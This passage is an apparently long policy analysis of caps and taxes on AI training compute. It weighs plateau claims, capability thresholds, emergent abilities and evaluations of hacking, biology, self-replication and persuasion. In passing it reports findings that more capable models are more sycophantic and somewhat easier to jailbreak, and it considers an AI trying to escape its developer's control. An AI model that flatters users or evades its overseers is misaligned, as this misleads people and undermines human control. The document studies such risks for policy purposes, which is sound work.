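| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only 2.2 percentage points. If a steep scaling return brings both more wealth and more danger, the value of the wealth soon levels off but nothing similar limits the danger, and the insurance argument depends on this asymmetry.

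The last two columns weaken the asymmetry a good deal. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because they are in what Jones calls "the same units" as the risk of extinction. So the asymmetry holds much better for an AI that makes people richer than for one that also halves the death rate, and a supporter of the cap has to say which kind of AI the cap would forgo. The answer also depends on who is asked, since poor people gain more from extra consumption and might reasonably accept more risk.

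Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to his model. Its original code contained an error. In the version corrected in August 2025, some pause is optimal under certain assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

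### Would a tax work better than a cap?

A government unsure of g might prefer to tax compute and leave the decision to developers, who know more. Economists often favour taxes for this reason. The standard analysis of when they are right is by Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, and its main result is

Δ = σ²·(B″ + C″) / (2·C″²)

Δ is the advantage of setting a price over ordering a quantity of something desirable, such as clean air. C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit rises as people supply more. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, which is negative because the benefit usually falls. σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of the cost of one more unit. A price is better if the cost of one more unit rises faster than its benefit falls, and otherwise a quantity is better.

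Weitzman's example of the second case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government does better to order that number, even though some of the planes will be expensive. If it offered a price per flight instead, it might get too few planes, which would be a disaster, or more than it needs, which would be a waste.

For compute, the good is restraint, measured in the tenfold steps that developers don't take. Each step forgone costs V'·g, and in the example that cost doesn't rise from one step to the next, so C″ is close to zero. Weitzman finds prices most dangerous in this case, because a small mistake in the price leads to far too much or far too little of the good.

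Suppose the government puts a $300 million tax on the tenfold larger run, and the developer keeps all the value of the resulting model. If returns are flat (g = 1), the run is worth $100 million, so the developer cancels it. If returns are steep (g = 10), the run is worth $1,000 million, so the developer pays the tax and trains the model. Raising the tax to $420 million, the average harm, changes neither decision. Only a tax above $1,000 million would stop the run when returns are steep, and that would have the same effect as the cap.

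The table compares the policies when harm rises linearly with the gain and when it rises with the gain's square. It leaves out running costs and assumes the run happens either in full or not at all. Tax revenue doesn't count as a gain, since the developer loses what the government receives.

| Policy | Harm from the run | Net benefit at g = 1 | Net benefit at g = 10 | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
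| Cap | 150·g | 50 | 500 | 140 |
| $300 million tax | 150·g | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Cap | 15·g² | −85 | 500 | 32 |
| $300 million tax | 15·g² | −85 | 0 | −68 |

(All amounts except g are in millions of dollars.)

When each extra unit of compute adds more harm than the last, the tax is worse than doing nothing, because it prevents the nearly harmless run and permits the more harmful one.

Weitzman derives his formula by assuming that the government's errors about costs and benefits are unrelated. In a footnote, he drops that assumption and finds that a positive correlation favours setting quantities over setting prices. Under a price, people supply less when supplying is expensive, which is when more is needed if costs and benefits move together. Here the correlation is perfect, because the cost and the benefit of restraint are both proportional to g. As long as that holds, g cancels out of the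 choice of cap, so a government can choose a cap without knowing g. It can't choose the right tax without knowing g, because a steeper return calls for a higher tax. The cancellation that defeats the cheap-pause argument therefore favours caps over taxes.

The usual advantage of taxes also works badly here. Weitzman notes that when many firms have different costs, a single price leaves production to those that can do it most cheaply. A tax on compute would leave the large runs to the developers who get the most capability from them. That is efficient if only useful products matter, but if more capable models are more dangerous, those are the developers a government should worry about most.

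A tax could instead depend on how capable the model turns out to be. At $150 million per point, the tax would be $1,500 million in the steep state, which would stop the run. Weitzman rejects instructions that vary with circumstances as too complicated, partly because often only the producer knows the circumstances. AI developers have this kind of advantage because, as Kaplan writes, they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be.

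A limit on the loss itself, as Pachocki proposes, also adjusts to g. If returns are flat, developers can use much more compute without reaching the limit, and if they are steep, the next run may cross it. A limit that allowed the run at g = 1 and blocked it at g = 10 would have an expected net benefit of $100 million in either version of the example. That is less than the cap's net benefit when harm is linear, but three times the cap's net benefit when harm curves.

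Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. They point out that someone has to check the measurements. If a developer changed how it divides text into tokens, or trained the model to predict several tokens at once, an auditor could find it hard to tell whether this was cheating, whereas counting chips is simpler.

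### How have claims of a plateau turned out?

The cap's value in these examples depends heavily on the 20%, which so far is invented. Since late 2024, well-informed people have announced several times that scaling had stalled, and what happened after those announcements is some evidence of how much to trust the next one.

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His claim was narrower than the headlines, and he also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Leaks suggested that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had seen the same plateau. In reply, the Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* pointed to continuing gains from later training and from models that reason for longer.

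The think tank was right about progress overall, which sped up as reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, only the measure based on the coding test WeirdML V2 shows steady progress throughout. That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), traces the speed-up to OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and in each case the pace roughly doubled. The November 2024 reports that AI had hit a wall appeared just as the pace was picking up.

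The pessimists looked right for longer about pretraining itself. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model, in February 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and the company wrote that it was not a frontier model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

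Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons why scaling paused without having reached a limit. Reasoning offered similar gains for much less money, and developers were short of chips. Josh You at Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and he did not expect one before 2027. So for most of the supposed plateau, nobody had done the training run that would have tested whether returns were flat.

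GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of whether returns are flat, and its result was mixed. In You's view, OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But thezvi notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, a much later model, have similar pretraining losses. The extra compute apparently lowered the loss, but customers benefited little.

The latest announcement came on 10 November 2026 from Stanford's AI100 study, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel found that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. Twelve days later, Pachocki published the figures showing OpenAI's loss falling faster than ever. The panel had warned that its report would be out of date by the time it was read. It also expected the next advances to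 come from smarter algorithms and smaller models, and OpenAI's figures don't rule that out.

It is unclear how much we can learn about g from the 2026 fall. Responding to the analysis by Cotra and Denain, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research and unused compute within a few months. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If it is right, the flat years are not evidence of a low g, and the steep months make g look higher than it is.

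Better data can produce the same effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Neither gain is a return to compute. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions may differ at the frontier.

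The fall in loss has not yet appeared as a jump in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December about why two capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

Claims of a plateau have been a poor guide to the pace of AI, even from people as well placed as Sutskever, so a government that hears another one should not be 95% sure of it. The next surge may not be far away. Pachocki thinks a similar wave of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). One chance in five of a steep state looks too low for AI progress in general. That figure is closer to a guess for the return to compute alone,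 because the record mixes compute with data and methods, but anything below the 14.5% at which the cap stops being worthwhile in the curved example would be hard to defend.

A higher probability also raises the cap's expected cost. At even odds, that cost is $550 million, which is no longer low, though the cap may be worth it because it prevents $757.5 million of harm if harm curves upwards.

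## Can a small gain in capability bring a large gain in danger?

The symmetry objection holds only if expected harm rises smoothly with capability. It fails if there is a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a serious harm becomes possible or much more likely. A model just above the threshold may be very dangerous while one just below it is nearly harmless, even if the two score almost the same on most tests.

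Suppose, as before, that each point of capability adds $100 million of value and $150 million of expected harm, but that expected harm also jumps by a further $3,000 million at a threshold half a point above today's best model. If g is 10, a cap that prevents one tenfold increase in compute gives up $1,000 million of value and prevents $4,500 million of expected harm, or $4.50 for each dollar. If g is 1, it gives up $100 million and prevents $3,150 million, or $31.50 for each dollar. The jump is the same size in both cases, so flat returns reduce the cost of the cap much more than its benefit, as the cheap-pause argument requires.

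*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, presents evidence of sharply diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's published results on programming problems, Lohn estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model about 90%. But Lohn added that relatively small improvements might "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities, which could justify a government in promoting or preventing them.

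### How small improvements add up over a long task

A small improvement can have a large effect when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes one mistake. Its chance of finishing n steps is p^n. Setting that equal to a chosen success rate, s, and solving for the number of steps gives the model's horizon:

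H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, the horizon grows very quickly as p approaches 1.

| Accuracy per step, p | Steps finished half the time | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | almost zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 61% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. When the accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If a model starts at 50% accuracy, with a horizon of one step, its horizon doubles each time its accuracy reaches 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, and each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give the illusion that progress is slowing.

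Their main experiment needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tried seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. The best model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish. The team chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each family.

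A model that stayed 99% accurate would have lasted 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen along the way. It fell partly because mistakes lead to more mistakes. Planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

The researchers also gave leading models of 2025 long lists of words in a single turn, to find the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an eighteenfold difference in length.

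The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that each succeeds or fails independently, and that the model never corrects itself. The planted errors show that the steps aren't independent for models that don't reason first. Ruling out self-correction is too pessimistic for work such as programming, where mistakes are often easy to find and undo. For dangerous tasks, the assumption of equal difficulty may be the most misleading. If an attack has 99 routine steps and one that the model gets right one time in a hundred, perfecting the routine steps still leaves it with a 1% chance of success. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

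Even where the formula holds, the threshold is not very sharp. For a long task of any fixed length, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate 22-fold. In Lohn's figures, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures. If errors per step fell at that rate, each tenfold increase would lengthen the horizon by about a third, and going from 69 steps to 693 would take eight such increases. If extra compute didn't reduce errors at all, the horizon wouldn't grow.

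The compounding of steps therefore gives more reason to doubt that returns are flat than to fear a small gain. If capability is measured by accuracy on short questions, g may be close to zero even while models are finishing much longer tasks. In that case, g is low only because of how capability was measured, and a cap would prevent useful work as well as harm.

### Useful work has thresholds too

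A model that can finish 693 steps of an attack can probably also finish 693 steps of bookkeeping. Lohn's examples of complex tasks that a small improvement might unlock are writing original malware and writing a best-selling novel. A large increase in value can therefore offset or outweigh a large increase in harm.

The table returns to the example with g = 1 and gives the useful threshold the same size as the dangerous one, $3,000 million.

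| Thresholds the larger run would cross | Value forgone ($ million) | Harm prevented ($ million) | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 150 | $1.50 |
| Dangerous only | 100 | 3,150 | $31.50 |
| Useful only | 3,100 | 150 | $0.05 |
| Both | 3,100 | 3,150 | $1.02 |

A capability threshold strengthens the case for a cap only if the larger training run would cross a dangerous threshold without also crossing a useful one. That requires either that the dangerous threshold comes first or that existing models have already passed the useful ones. The second is hard to believe, since many diseases still lack cures that a more capable model might help find.

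The dangerous threshold might come first, in part because criminals can often tolerate failure. A business that lets a model handle payments may need it to be right 99% of the time, while a criminal who loses nothing by retrying may be content with one success in ten. At p = 0.999, the horizon formula gives about 10 steps for a 99% success rate and about 2,300 steps for a 10% success rate. If both jobs took the same number of steps, the model would be useful to the criminal long before the business could rely on it.

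This doesn't hold for every kind of harm or work. A mathematician can throw away nine wrong proofs if a computer can confirm the tenth. But an AI system trying to escape its developer's control might be caught at its first mistake, so it would need to be very reliable. Dangerous tasks may also be longer. A supporter of the cap who relies on a threshold has to make the case separately for each harm.

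### What if nobody knows where the threshold is?

The examples so far place the dangerous threshold just above today's best model. Suppose instead that a government knows only that the threshold lies somewhere in the next 50 points, with every position equally likely. A run that gains g points then has a g/50 chance of crossing it, which is 20% for a 10-point gain and 2% for a 1-point gain. If crossing the threshold adds $7,500 million of harm, and nothing else adds any, the cap prevents $1,500 million of expected harm when the gain is 10 points and $150 million when it is 1 point.

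Those are the same amounts as in the original example, where each point added $150 million of harm. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the 50 points, expected harm again rises in a straight line, so the symmetry objection applies in full. Flat returns reduce the risk of crossing an unknown threshold, just as they reduce everything else, without removing the threshold. At g = 1, developers would need ten tenfold increases in compute to gain as much capability as one brings at g = 10.

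The result changes if the government has some idea of the threshold's position.

| Where the threshold may lie | Chance of crossing, g = 10 | Chance of crossing, g = 1 | Harm prevented per dollar, g = 10 | Harm prevented per dollar, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the next 50 points | 20% | 2% | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Within the next 2 points | 100% | 50% | $7.50 | $37.50 |
| Between 5 and 50 points away | 11% | 0% | $0.83 | $0 |

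Flat returns make the cap much more worthwhile if the threshold is very close, but useless if it is at least five points away. A supporter of the cap therefore needs some reason to think the threshold is not only possible but more likely to lie in the next point than in a typical later one, such as tests in which present models almost succeed at something dangerous.

Such evidence can also show that the cap is too late. OpenAI had already trained Astra when it concluded that the model might be at the "critical" level for hacking.

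The size of the jump matters too. If 50 abilities each added $150 million of harm, one at each point of capability, total harm would rise in small, even steps, almost in a straight line. A small gain in capability can bring a large gain in danger only if a single threshold accounts for much of the danger.

### Are sudden jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then did far better.

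One case shows why it is risky to announce a plateau. On a test of word meanings in context, even the largest version of GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the major design changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that such jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of a perfect answer is about p^L, the same arithmetic as in the horizon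 formula. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's sums, performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing with more questions also showed that even the small models got some sums completely right.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that loss on six such tests improved while scores were still near chance, but noted that some jumps occur on simple classification tests, where partial credit isn't the issue.

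The mirage argument is only partly reassuring about danger. If it holds, researchers could predict some jumps by measuring the smooth improvement underneath. But a strict scoring rule is often the right one for harm, because an intruder who completes two-thirds of an attack doesn't control the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder. Yet it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

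More recent work has found jumps that don't disappear under a gentler scoring rule, but luck plays a large part in them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers that set each run's starting point. They tested the models on adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to do this and one that hadn't.

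The team saw a similar split when they reset part of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, and others scored close to zero. A model three times the size learned the format every time. In both experiments, the two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of counting right answers. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also reports that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not this kind of split.

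*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside language models during a jump in ability. These models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. The researchers studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers appeared abruptly, between one saved copy of a model and the next, as several heads learned the right pattern. Transferring those attention patterns into the earlier copy gave it the ability too. Larger models tended to learn the sequence sooner, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs succeeded.

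The saved copies were at most 1,000 training steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, so a jump took less than 1% of training. But the largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and each ability consisted of predicting one token correctly. These results are far from showing that models learn to hack or design weapons as abruptly.

These results support the symmetry objection more than they might seem to. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with model size. If the same is true of a dangerous ability, a slightly larger training run is slightly more likely to produce it, so expected harm rises gradually even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

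The only sharp boundary was a minimum size, below which no model learned to add the longer numbers. A cap below such a minimum would prevent the ability, at least with current methods, while a cap above it would only make the ability less likely. The overall risk also grows as more developers train models. If each permitted run has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous ability, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of producing it at least once.

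### Placing a cap just below a threshold

To put a cap just below a danger threshold, a regulator would have to know which ability makes the harm possible and how reliable it needs to be. The regulator would then have to work out how much training compute produces that ability.

Lohn suggests breaking complex tasks into simpler subtasks that improve predictably with scale, and using the subtasks to locate the threshold. A regulator could measure accuracy on each subtask in small models, extend the trends to larger ones and multiply the predicted accuracies.

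That works only if the subtasks are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Some tests behaved differently in another study with a slightly different set-up. None of these tests measured dangerous abilities, which may be more or less predictable.

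*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had more success by estimating how well models with a given amount of pretraining compute can do after later training. Based on results from thousands of models, it estimates that 10^24 FLOP is enough to score about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. On four of six tests, curves fitted to older models also worked well for newer ones. In mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising, so a regulator who relied on the old curve would have set the cap too high.

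Their curves mark the level that about 98% of models stay below. A company can sensibly use that level to plan its budget, but a regulator has to worry about the roughly 2% of models that exceed it.

The scaling return also affects how precisely a regulator can place the cap. If each tenfold increase in compute adds g points, an error of x points in the threshold becomes an error of x/g tenfold steps in compute. Suppose the best estimate of the threshold is 3 points above today's best model, give or take 2, so a cautious regulator allows a gain of only one point. If g is 10, the cap is about 1.26 times today's largest run, and the threshold is probably at about twice that run. If g is 1, the cap is ten times today's largest run, and the threshold is probably at a thousand times that run.

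With compute growing fivefold a year, developers in the flat case would take about 17 months to reach the cap and more than four years to reach the threshold. That would give the regulator time to improve the estimate before the cap stopped anyone, but it would also give developers time to cross the threshold with better methods.

The regulator needs the same information about useful abilities. In this example, if a cure for a common disease lay two points away and the danger three, a cap that allowed only one point of progress would be a poor choice, because a two-point cap would allow the cure and still prevent the danger.

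A regulator who can't forecast the threshold could instead require tests during training and stop a run when the model gets close to it. The tests would have to be frequent, since Baherwani and colleagues saw abilities appear within a tiny part of a run. They should also give partial credit, because a pass-or-fail score can hide progress. No model finished AISI's simulated attack until Mythos Preview, but the previous best model had already completed half the steps.

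## Do dangerous abilities grow at the same rate as useful ones?

In the symmetry objection, usefulness and danger depend on a single scale of capability, so flat returns slow both by the same amount. A supporter of the cap can reply that larger models may have almost stopped getting better at the work customers pay for, but are still getting better at breaking into computers. In that case, a cap would prevent a lot of danger while giving up very little usefulness.

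### Two scaling returns instead of one

Suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute adds g_useful points of useful ability and g_danger points of dangerous ability. V' is now the value of one more useful point, and R' is the expected harm from one more dangerous point. The value that a cap forgoes is then V'·g_useful·D and the harm it prevents is R'·g_danger·D, so the scaling return no longer cancels:

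benefit / cost ≈ (R' / V') · (g_danger / g_useful)

The table keeps V' at $100 million, R' at $150 million and D at 1.

| g_useful | g_danger | Value forgone ($ million) | Harm prevented ($ million) | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | $1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 150 | $1.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,500 | $15.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 150 | $0.15 |

If only usefulness has flattened, the cap prevents $15 of expected harm for each dollar it costs, and the cheap-pause argument works. If only danger has flattened, the cap costs a billion dollars and prevents very little harm. With these values of R' and V', the cap breaks even when danger grows two thirds as fast as usefulness.

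The symmetry objection can hold even if the two returns are unequal. If danger always grows half as fast as usefulness, the cap prevents 75 cents of harm per dollar whether returns are steep or flat. The supporter avoids the objection only if g_useful has fallen proportionally more than g_danger.

One reason to expect the growth of dangerous and useful abilities to slow together is that many abilities are both. For example, attacking a program and repairing it both start with finding the flaw. AISI calls such abilities dual-use in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and applies the term to laboratory biology as well as hacking.

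Test scores don't give the ratio directly. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points to a science exam and 2 points to a measure of persuasion, it doesn't follow that usefulness is growing six times as fast, because points on the two tests aren't comparable. The products V'·g_useful and R'·g_danger are in dollars and don't depend on the choice of test, but they are as hard to estimate as V' and R' themselves. Studies can at least show whether a particular danger keeps rising as models grow, and whether it rises in step with useful abilities.

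Ideally, researchers would train a series of models on the same data with the same methods, changing only the compute. Most instead compare existing models, which differ in many other ways, or follow the best models over time, which mixes the effects of more compute with those of better methods.

### Dangerous knowledge rises with general capability

The best evidence for a common scale comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). In *Safetywashing*, they examined whether tests of AI safety measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined 12 common benchmarks, using the weighting that best separates the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then compared it with each model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone carry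 out an attack.

| Area of dangerous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.0% | 85.7% |

These figures are high. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 67.5% on average, although a combined score is less noisy than a single test and so tends to correlate better with other measures.

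Compute varied across the models in this study, and Ren and colleagues had estimates of it for 21 of them. But the models came from different developers, who used different data and methods, so the study can't isolate the effect of compute.

The correlations also compare rankings, which contain no information about rates. For example, four models might have general scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The correlation is 100% if their danger scores are 10, 11, 12 and 13, and also if they are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The result is strong evidence that dangerous knowledge rises when general capability does, but it doesn't show whether g_danger is much smaller or much larger than g_useful.

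The rate at which useful abilities grow with compute can be roughly estimated. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, they rose by about 17 points, though with much more scatter. These gains partly reflect better methods, since newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. GPQA is also not a clean test of useful abilities alone, because some of its questions are about biology and chemistry, which can be relevant to dangerous abilities too.

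Models can be dangerous in ways other than knowing how to do harm, and these other dangers follow compute less closely. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of about 67%. More capable models were also somewhat easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering forbidden requests, but the correlation with compute was only 9% to 23%, depending on the attack.

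In a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI similarly found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort developers put into their defences seemed to matter most. So R', the expected harm from one more point of dangerous ability, can rise or fall a lot while compute stays the same.

Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, and both kinds of ability have risen a lot since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They also report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. The two results fit a common scale, but they come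 from different models and don't show how fast either ability is growing.

### Hacking and biology over time

AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems for dangerous abilities and for some useful ones. Its December 2025 report gives these changes in the best models' results.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
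| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Tasks a model would need to copy itself to other computers | under 5% success (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts with PhDs (2022) | 60% above them (2025) |

Models also helped people without a scientific background write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. But models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. These results are for language models, and specialised models that learn from DNA or protein sequences may improve at a different rate.

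Success rates are hard to compare because they can't go above 100%, so task length is a better measure. In a 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measured the length of hacking tasks by the hours an expert would need to do them. It estimated that, as of February 2026, the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated from METR's results that the equivalent length for software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months.

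At those rates, the hacking tasks AI can complete get about 5.9 times longer in a year, and the software tasks about 7.2 times longer. The gap is too small to mean much, since leaving out a single model can put AISI's estimate of the doubling time anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison of g_danger with g_useful, and it gives a ratio near 1. But hacking is a kind of software work, so the two would probably grow at similar rates even if biology abilities did not.

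Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the hacking trend predicted. They completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure how good the models were. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had just solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which nobody had planted a flaw.

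Useful abilities seem to have sped up too. Fable 5.2 was also above the trend on the general index, and adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. Hacking may have sped up more than other work, but the tests can't settle this because they are too easy for the newest models.

None of these trends measures how ability changes with compute. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the version AISI tested earlier. Developers can make such improvements without a larger pretraining run. Trends over time measure g_danger and g_useful only if better methods helped both kinds of ability equally.

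For example, suppose again that the largest runs grow by 0.7 of a tenfold step a year, and that useful and dangerous ability both rise by 14 points a year. If better methods account for 3.5 of the useful points and 10.5 of the dangerous ones, then g_useful is 15 and g_danger is 5. A cap on compute would then prevent 50 cents of harm per dollar, even though both abilities rise at the same rate. If methods instead accounted for 10.5 of the useful points and 3.5 of the dangerous ones, the cap would prevent $4.50 of harm per dollar.

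### Persuasion gains little from scale

Researchers have measured how political persuasion relates to compute more carefully than they have for any other danger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages about 10 American political issues. They then asked 25,982 people for their opinions, after showing a message to some of them and not to others. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

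A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, or 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns, but in the terms used here the scaling return is steady. They also tested whether the gain per tenfold increase changed at larger sizes and found no significant evidence that it did.

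The researchers' better reason for expecting a ceiling is that larger models seemed to persuade people mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer had a statistically significant effect. The best models already had perfect marks for both, so a bigger model would have little room to improve on either.

Those people only read a message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports a larger study in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed politics with one of 19 models. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The researchers measured scale by pretraining compute, which varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and gave some of the models identical training after pretraining. Their study therefore comes closest of these to isolating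 the effect of compute.

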